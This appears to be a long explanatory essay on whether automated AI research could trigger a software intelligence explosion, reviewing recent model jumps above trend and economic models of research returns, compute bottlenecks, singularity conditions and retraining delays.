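In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people outside the field had heard of, released a reasoning model called R1 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, one of the places where Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario put the decisive AI project. The company let anyone download R1 and explained how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, at the time the largest such loss for any company.

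R1 shows that, in one sense, important advances can come from unexpected places. Investors had assumed that a company needed far more money and chips than DeepSeek seemed to have to make such an advance. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the underlying model, V3, at about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips.

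But R1 was not ahead of the trend. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier, so DeepSeek had only caught up with the leaders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that month that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly to be expected when the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's progress, since Anthropic is a competitor and he was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But DeepSeek's earlier releases support his argument. The company had started a price war in China with an earlier model in May 2024 and had shown a preview of R1 in November.

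The investors were surprised because they hadn't been watching the company, not because of what AI could do. A small-group takeoff needs a little-known group to become a serious competitor and then get far ahead of everyone else. R1 is good evidence that the first step can happen, but no evidence for the second.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A better candidate for a jump came in April 2026 from Anthropic, a widely watched company. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. The model's system card, the developer's published report on its testing, also includes a measurement of how far the model was above the earlier trend.

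Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index statistically estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic's version used about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The scores of Anthropic's best models had been rising along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored above that line.

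On one reading of Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview scored about 161, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the earlier trend of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic compared the slope of the trend line before and after a chosen model. Depending on which model it chose, progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast. The highest figure depends on just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If progress was 4.3 times as fast for two months, Mythos Preview was about six and a half months ahead of the earlier trend. The margin of error is large because few of the tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic also warned that a different reasonable choice of tests could change the result.

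This is tiny by AI Impacts' standard. A moderate jump would have needed a gain of 157 points beyond the expected two months of progress, and a large jump ten times that. But AI Impacts chose its thresholds for things like ships and bridges. A ten-year jump in AI would be like going overnight from the systems of 2016, before anyone had invented the transformer, to those of 2026, such as Mythos Preview. AI advances so quickly that a one-year jump could matter a great deal, and even a four-month jump might if a company used the lead well.

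Mythos Preview may have risen above the old trend simply because it is a bigger model. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released about a week later, was only about one point above that trend by Anthropic's own measurement, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this gap as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its extra size. He adds that Anthropic probably waited longer than usual before evaluating Mythos Preview, which would make the jump look larger than it was. On this view, the jump came from training a larger kind of model, a step Anthropic can't repeat every two months.

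Anthropic instead credits specific advances by its human researchers, made without much help from AI, but it keeps the details secret. The two explanations are compatible, since an advance in training might help large models most, as Gundlach and colleagues would predict. If the advance had worked equally well at every size, Opus 4.7 should probably have shown more of the benefit.

Later models' scores fit a single jump better than a lasting acceleration. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, and Anthropic again reported no sign of further acceleration. That score is only about a point higher than Mythos Preview seems to have scored in April, although the scale may have shifted between the two. The 95 percent interval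 for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169, a range equal to about eight months of progress at the old rate. A four-month jump is therefore hard to distinguish from noise in any one model's score, and the case for a real jump depends on several models in a row staying above the old trend.

The jump was clearer in hacking than in the overall score. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded 83 percent of the time on a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen public tests, most of which measure how well AI can build working attacks, and called the model "a major advance in exploit development". An attack requires many correct steps in a row, so the ability to build one should improve abruptly even when the overall score doesn't.

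### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on one test then rose even more steeply. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

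This can't be converted into years of earlier progress, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. For much the same reason, AI Impacts left out cases in which a measure first rises from zero. The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, offers a rough comparison. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent eighteen months later.

The software around a model also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost thirty points more than it scored with the standard setup. Part of the difference between the March result and the adapted November result therefore comes from the change of setup.

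Steady improvement could produce a rise like this. Suppose the odds of success start at 1 to 99 and double every month. The score is 1 percent at the start, 14 percent after four months, 39 percent after six and 72 percent after eight. The underlying rate stays constant, but an observer who checked in March, July and November would see a model that could hardly play the games, then one that usually lost, then one that usually won.

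## Whether automated research would outrun diminishing returns

A software intelligence explosion requires automated researchers to multiply faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists had a method for comparing these two rates long before anyone automated AI research, and most estimates of whether an explosion is possible use it.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply this version of it to AI:

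d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of a company's software, roughly how much the company gets out of a given amount of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. *E* is the amount of research labor. The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra labor helps. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if *λ* is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.5, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

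Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, which is *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. This rate rises with research labor and falls as the software improves. If *β* is 1 and the staff stays the same size, doubling software quality halves its growth rate. A company with human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to maintain steady growth.

After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*), where *c* is another constant. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if *λ* is larger than *β*, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if *λ* is smaller.

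Researchers usually write the condition for an explosion as *r* = *λ*/*β* > 1. When *r* is 2, doubling the research effort doubles software quality twice. In Forethought's toy model of AI researchers writing papers, *r* was about 1.7 when each doubling of efficiency took 1.5 times as many papers as the last. When each doubling took three times as many, *r* was about 0.6, so progress slowed.

### Why harder ideas don't settle it

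Ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and individual companies. The density of chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the rate of productivity growth. A given amount of research now adds about a forty-first as much to growth as it did in the 1930s.

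This shows only that *β* is above zero, which doesn't rule out an explosion. An explosion requires *β* to be below *λ*. Bloom and colleagues assume that *λ* is 1, so *r* is 1 divided by *β*. They estimate that *β* is 3.4 for the whole economy, which makes *r* about 0.3. For chips they estimate that *β* is only 0.2, because chip density grew by around 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent. That makes *r* about 5.

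Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips some 32 million times as dense, and says it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. If chips had designed their own successors, and a chip twice as dense had done twice as much of the work, the workforce would have grown by a factor of millions, when a factor of 18 was enough to keep density doubling.

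Chips didn't do this, and the same calculation for corn yields gives a *β* between 4.5 and 7.2. The value of *r* varies so much between fields that estimating it for AI requires data on AI.

### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example where *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. That makes *r* about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

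They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on how fast software has recently been reducing the compute needed for training. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. Growth is ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks, and the software is 512 times as good as at the start. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, quality would become infinite within 19 months. In reality, *r* would eventually have to fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

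The result changes a lot with *r*. The table keeps *λ* at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies *β*.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 63% | 12 months | 63× |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11× |
| 1.2 | 85% | 23 months | 4× |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years | The same |
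| 0.8 | 127% | 11 years | One ninth |

When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last. The first three take 4.5, 5.7 and 7.3 months, so after 17 months the software is about eight times as good instead of 512 times.

But the example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate gain from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones. Suppose automation made research ten times faster on the first day. Even with an *r* of 0.8, the first doubling would take two weeks and all nine would take 13 months. Progress would slow throughout and end near today's pace, but the company would still have had a fast takeoff. *r* mainly determines what happens in the long run, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Simulations of the whole process, such as the one behind Forethought's *How quick and big would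 a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), need a starting speed as well as *r*.

The individual values of *λ* and *β* also matter. Taken literally, a *λ* of 1.40 means that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress nearly 16,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill, who made these estimates, call a *λ* above 1 unrealistic but hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one alone. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but progress would take 32 months to become ten times as fast, so the 17-month figure is even less certain than *r*.

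### Estimating *r* for AI

If software has been improving at a steady rate, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if quality doubles every year and research effort doubles every 18 months, *r* is 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89, is for language models, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71. It is therefore plausible that *r* is above 1, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning also include values below 1, at which the loop would die out.

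*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with other published estimates. Forethought's range is 1 to 4, which is more favorable to an explosion. The range is wide partly because software has improved at different rates in different fields. For example, the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months for image recognition, but every 25 days for the video game Dota. An estimate for chess programs is only 0.83. Chess has much better data on progress than the other fields because programs have ratings going back decades, but it may not tell us much about language models.

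Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. A count of language papers leaves out computer vision research, for example, even though language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information between a network's layers that owes a lot to that research. If software quality doubled ten times while the number of language papers doubled eight times, *r* would seem to be 1.25. But if research effort in all the relevant fields had doubled only five times, *r* would really be 2, and if it had doubled twelve times, *r* would be 0.83. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, which would have the same problem.

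Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise *r*, because research at universities has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. Each year from late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model software improved about threefold. With their suggested weights of two thirds for compute and one third for staff, *r* comes to about 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic research, but it shows that a different measure of research effort can easily move *r* to the other side of 1.

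A more basic problem is that compute grew quickly throughout the period behind these estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found that two of the changes that improved efficiency pay off mainly at large scale. Without those two, efficiency improved by only about 9 percent a year. If research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly Tadepalli's estimate for leading AI companies, a 9 percent improvement implies an *r* of about 0.1.

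That is probably too pessimistic. A company with a large cluster could still benefit from a new idea that works only at large scale, even if the cluster never grew. But it would no longer get the extra gains that old ideas bring as clusters grow, so Chan and colleagues expect *r* to be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest. They also say it might be higher, because most estimates count only gains from the first stage of training and leave out later training and better tools for the finished model.

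Experiments need compute too, and Ho and Whitfill calculate that one simple adjustment for this would cut *r* to a third of its value, putting all their estimates below 1.

### More AI researchers or better ones

In the growth equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would probably have little effect on the world.

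Tadepalli's alternative model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the same chips are spread across all of them, so the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow. An explosion needs both, and in the long run the slower of the two determines the rate of progress.

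Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed task has been falling. By these estimates, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the 2.4-fold growth in research staff, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of that growth seems to come from software and the rest from compute. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about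 60 percent of the work people still have to do. If people still did 40 percent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 16 percent and the next with about 6. The resulting *r* for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, and both versions of *r* were above 1 in 49 percent of them. That share depends on a simplified model and on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest did.

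The model leaves out some routes to an explosion. In the model, people always do some share of the work, however small, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. It also treats an AI that is better than any human at choosing experiments as merely more efficient at that task. If superhuman research taste is worth much more than having more ordinary researchers, the model underestimates the chance of an explosion.

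*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is now, while AI does only part of the research. It combines two effects of better software, which makes further ideas harder to find but also provides more capable AI to look for them. When AI does all the research, the paper's condition for accelerating progress reduces to *λ* > *β*. For today's partly automated research, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, and they think it is rising. Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the loop could weaken again if the company ran short of another input, such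 as data.

### Limits on working in parallel

The growth equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Even if *λ* is only 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers joined the staff, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

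Better tools can raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, the engineers could test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the useful amount of research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work.

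If that technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate forever. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips still requires an *r* of at least 1, but even an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

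AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the other copies know, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together, because Bohr thought differently. Developers may learn to make their AI researchers more varied, but today's copies are much more alike than the members of a human team.

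Trammell still expects automated research to cause an explosion in technology, so his argument is mainly a reason to distrust precise dates. The 17 months in the example above, for instance, rests on the assumption that a workforce 512 times larger runs into no such limit.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Nearly all the evidence on *r* comes from records collected for other purposes. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from those records, and propose experiments instead.

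One proposed experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data by controlling which data and algorithms each model gets. If better data accounts for most of the progress, an explosion seems less likely, though AI could also help produce the data. Another would randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful advances they made. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones.

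Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then check whether better coordination tools raised that limit. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of the problem.

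One reader of Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader would rather study the tasks AI has to take over and what stops it from doing them, such as needing too many examples to learn from. That would help predict when full automation might arrive, but not whether progress would speed up afterwards.

The most informative experiments may be the hardest to run. To test whether an idea works at the scale of the leading models, researchers need enough compute to train one, and only a few organizations have that much.

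## Whether computing power and training time would slow the feedback loop

The growth equation includes the number of researchers, but not the chips they need for experiments or the months it takes to train a new model. A company that automated its research would suddenly have millions of researchers but no additional chips. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to the idea that automation could make software progress ten times faster, though he didn't think it was decisive.

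### Many researchers and few chips

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week, then hires 90 more researchers but buys no chips. The new researchers might make up for the missing experiments by checking code before each run, working out on paper which ideas will fail, and learning more from each result. If so, researchers and chips are substitutes. But if only an experiment can show whether an idea works, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips. Researchers and chips are then complements, because adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

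Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). A common formula for total research effort, *F*, is

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

where *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is research labor and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. The two inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1 the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). The table gives both inputs equal weight and adds labor without adding compute.

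| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | No limit |

Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value equivalent to 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

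A 30-fold ceiling on how much AI can speed up research would stop progress from accelerating forever, but it would still allow a burst of rapid progress. Suppose software had been doubling in quality every 4.5 months, AI made research 30 times faster overnight, and each doubling then took twice as much research as the one before. The first doubling would take four and a half days and the fifth would take 72. Software would become 32 times as good in less than five months, instead of nearly two years. Progress would fall below its old pace only after that.

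### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the more this ratio should rise. Their first estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which means that compute per employee rose about sixfold when the relative price of compute halved. This estimate implies that chips and researchers are strong substitutes.

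But the leading models grew enormously over those years, and an experiment that was informative in 2016 might reveal little about a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments near the scale of the leading models instead of counting calculations. The resulting estimate of *σ* was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the top row of the table, where extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

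A made-up example shows how the same data can support opposite conclusions about whether chips can replace researchers. Suppose a company's salaries stay the same while the price of a calculation falls tenfold and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment that uses a fixed share of such a run now costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, compute rises from half of the company's research budget to four fifths. If research depends on the number of calculations, the company is spending a larger share of its budget on an input that became cheaper, as it would if chips could replace researchers. If research depends on large experiments, the company is spending a larger share on an input that became more expensive, as it would if it couldn't do without those experiments.

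Whether an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If they are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu's condition is the familiar one, that *λ* must be larger than *β*. If *σ* is exactly 1, *λ* counts only in proportion to labor's weight, so a weight of one third would cut *r* from 1.39 to 0.46 in Chan and colleagues' example. If labor and compute are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

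The data can't show which version is right. The headcounts include employees who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant for a decade, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

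Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two estimates may define experiments differently, and an error in the ratio does not affect *σ* if it is the same factor every year. But because the estimates differ 27-fold, there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed constant.

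The first version's result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as similar, but 2.58 is above the threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it, although the data are not precise enough to distinguish 0.89 from 1. Both later co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

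That paper suggests surveying research managers as a cheap way to learn more. The survey would ask how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If they thought that doubling either one alone would hardly help but doubling both would help a lot, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements. Managers have never led a million AI researchers, so their answers would be most useful for small changes.

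### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Chan and colleagues conclude that limited compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading models, which is unclear. The main reason for doubt is that small runs can be informative, and OpenAI used them to predict GPT-4's loss. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, the chips for one full-scale experiment can run a thousand small ones.

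However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could test ideas at a thousandth of full scale, then a ten-thousandth, and so on. Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is also easier than identifying a new design that pays off only at that scale, as the transformer largely did.

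AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Davidson suggests that they could catch subtle bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and spend weeks analyzing what it showed. They could also plan experiments for the whole company instead of team by team. These savings could be large if companies waste many of their runs today, but would shrink as the waste disappeared.

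Some improvements need few or no large experiments. Developers can give a finished model better instructions or tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, often with less than 1 percent of the original compute. Davidson reports that one such improvement can often raise performance in some area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would. Abundant AI labor might find many more, though nobody knows how far a model can improve this way before the company has to train a new one.

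Forethought notes that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient, so the feedback loop might ease its own shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu argue that it might not. Suppose a company can run ten experiments at the scale of its best model, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. It could now run 20 of the old experiments, but it will also use the better software to train a more capable model on the same chips. An experiment at the new model's scale takes as many chips as an old one did before the improvement, so the company can still run only ten at that scale.

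The company could avoid this by leaving its best model as it is and using every gain in efficiency to run more copies and more experiments. Labor and experiments would then grow together, so neither would hold back the other. But the copies would be no more capable than before, so this works only if adding researchers of the same ability keeps producing improvements. Tadepalli's model doesn't cover this case, because it leaves out the compute that experiments need.

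A shortage of training compute could be an even harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They use this case to show what could happen if better algorithms keep depending on larger training runs, as many have so far.

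But they also point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the current scale. The stock wouldn't stay completely fixed, since the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But if progress had to wait for those new chips, it would no longer be a software explosion.

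### Why some models reach infinity

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for experiments to finish and models to train. The growth equation leaves out these delays, and Ord argues that this makes the most extreme kind of explosion seem easier to reach than it is.

Ord writes the equation for fully automated research as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*. His *r* is the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, while Chan and colleagues' *r* is the ratio *λ*/*β*. Both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but they usually differ elsewhere. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. The two are easy to confuse because both are 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example.

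When Ord's exponent is above 1, each doubling of *A* takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. As in the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, these times add up to a finite total, so *A* becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, but the equation might still describe much of the growth in *A*.

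The singularity comes from assuming that growth follows a power of *A*. If d*A*/d*t* is *A* log *A* instead, successive doublings could take roughly 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking about 1/*n* as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit, so *A* never becomes infinite, though it eventually outgrows every exponential. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible because it avoided infinity.

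### Progress in rounds

The equation also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real feedback loops work in rounds, because a better model can't help with research until someone has built it. Suppose software quality starts at 2, and each three-month round adds the square of the current quality. If the same growth were continuous, quality would become infinite after six weeks. With rounds, quality would still be 2 at that point, halfway through the first round. It would reach 6 at the end of that round, then 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 at the end of the next three. This is extremely fast growth, but quality is still finite at the end of the year because it has increased only four times, each time by a finite amount.

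A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some date. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times of the rounds must add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many ever-shorter stretches. Second, the improvements must add up without limit, though each one can be tiny.

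Even enormous gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds don't shorten fast enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, there is no singularity even when each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. With slightly shorter rounds of 1/*n*^1.01 years, there is a singularity even when the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. He imagined AIs taking over the work of making chips faster, at a time when chip speeds doubled about every two years. Because the AIs would run on the new chips, each doubling would halve the time needed for the next. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. The next table compares this series with a loop that doubles capability every three months.

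| Time since the start | Solomonoff's series | Fixed three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 256× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4,096× |
| 3.5 years | 8× | 16,384× |
| 3.75 years | 16× | 32,768× |
| 4 years | Infinite | 65,536× |

The fixed rounds never produce a singularity, but they are far ahead of Solomonoff's series for almost the whole four years, and the series overtakes them only in the last hour. A takeoff could still happen over months without a singularity. If each three-month round brought a tenfold gain, capability would rise a thousandfold in nine months. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous because it would fit a decade of progress into each year.

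Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes could shrink to nothing. Some rounds are already short, since an AI can redesign the software around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while the rounds got shorter, then settle into a very fast but steady exponential once they reached their minimum length. It would level off later as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

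A singularity in one measure of AI ability might not mean much. METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI completed every kind of task in the test perfectly, but that AI might still lack creativity or learn new things slowly.

### Retraining a model from scratch

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If a company had to train every new generation from scratch, training time could determine how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much this would slow the loop.

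Forethought's median guess is that after full automation, software would have to double five times before the pace of software progress doubled. The company would need a sixth doubling to halve training time as well. It would use that doubling to train faster instead of building a more capable model, so acceleration would take about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where a single doubling was enough, retraining would raise the required doublings to two and slow acceleration much more. This assumes that the company can spread a training run over enough chips to finish it faster.

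Davidson made a similar point in his 2023 talk. If AI researchers had made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could train for three months and get the full gain, or stop after one month and still get a 3,333-fold gain. When software improves that quickly, the company has little reason to train for the full three months.

Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly and software initially doubles in efficiency about once a month. It calculates how long software efficiency would take to become infinite, with and without retraining.

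| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if runs start at 30 days | With retraining, if runs start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

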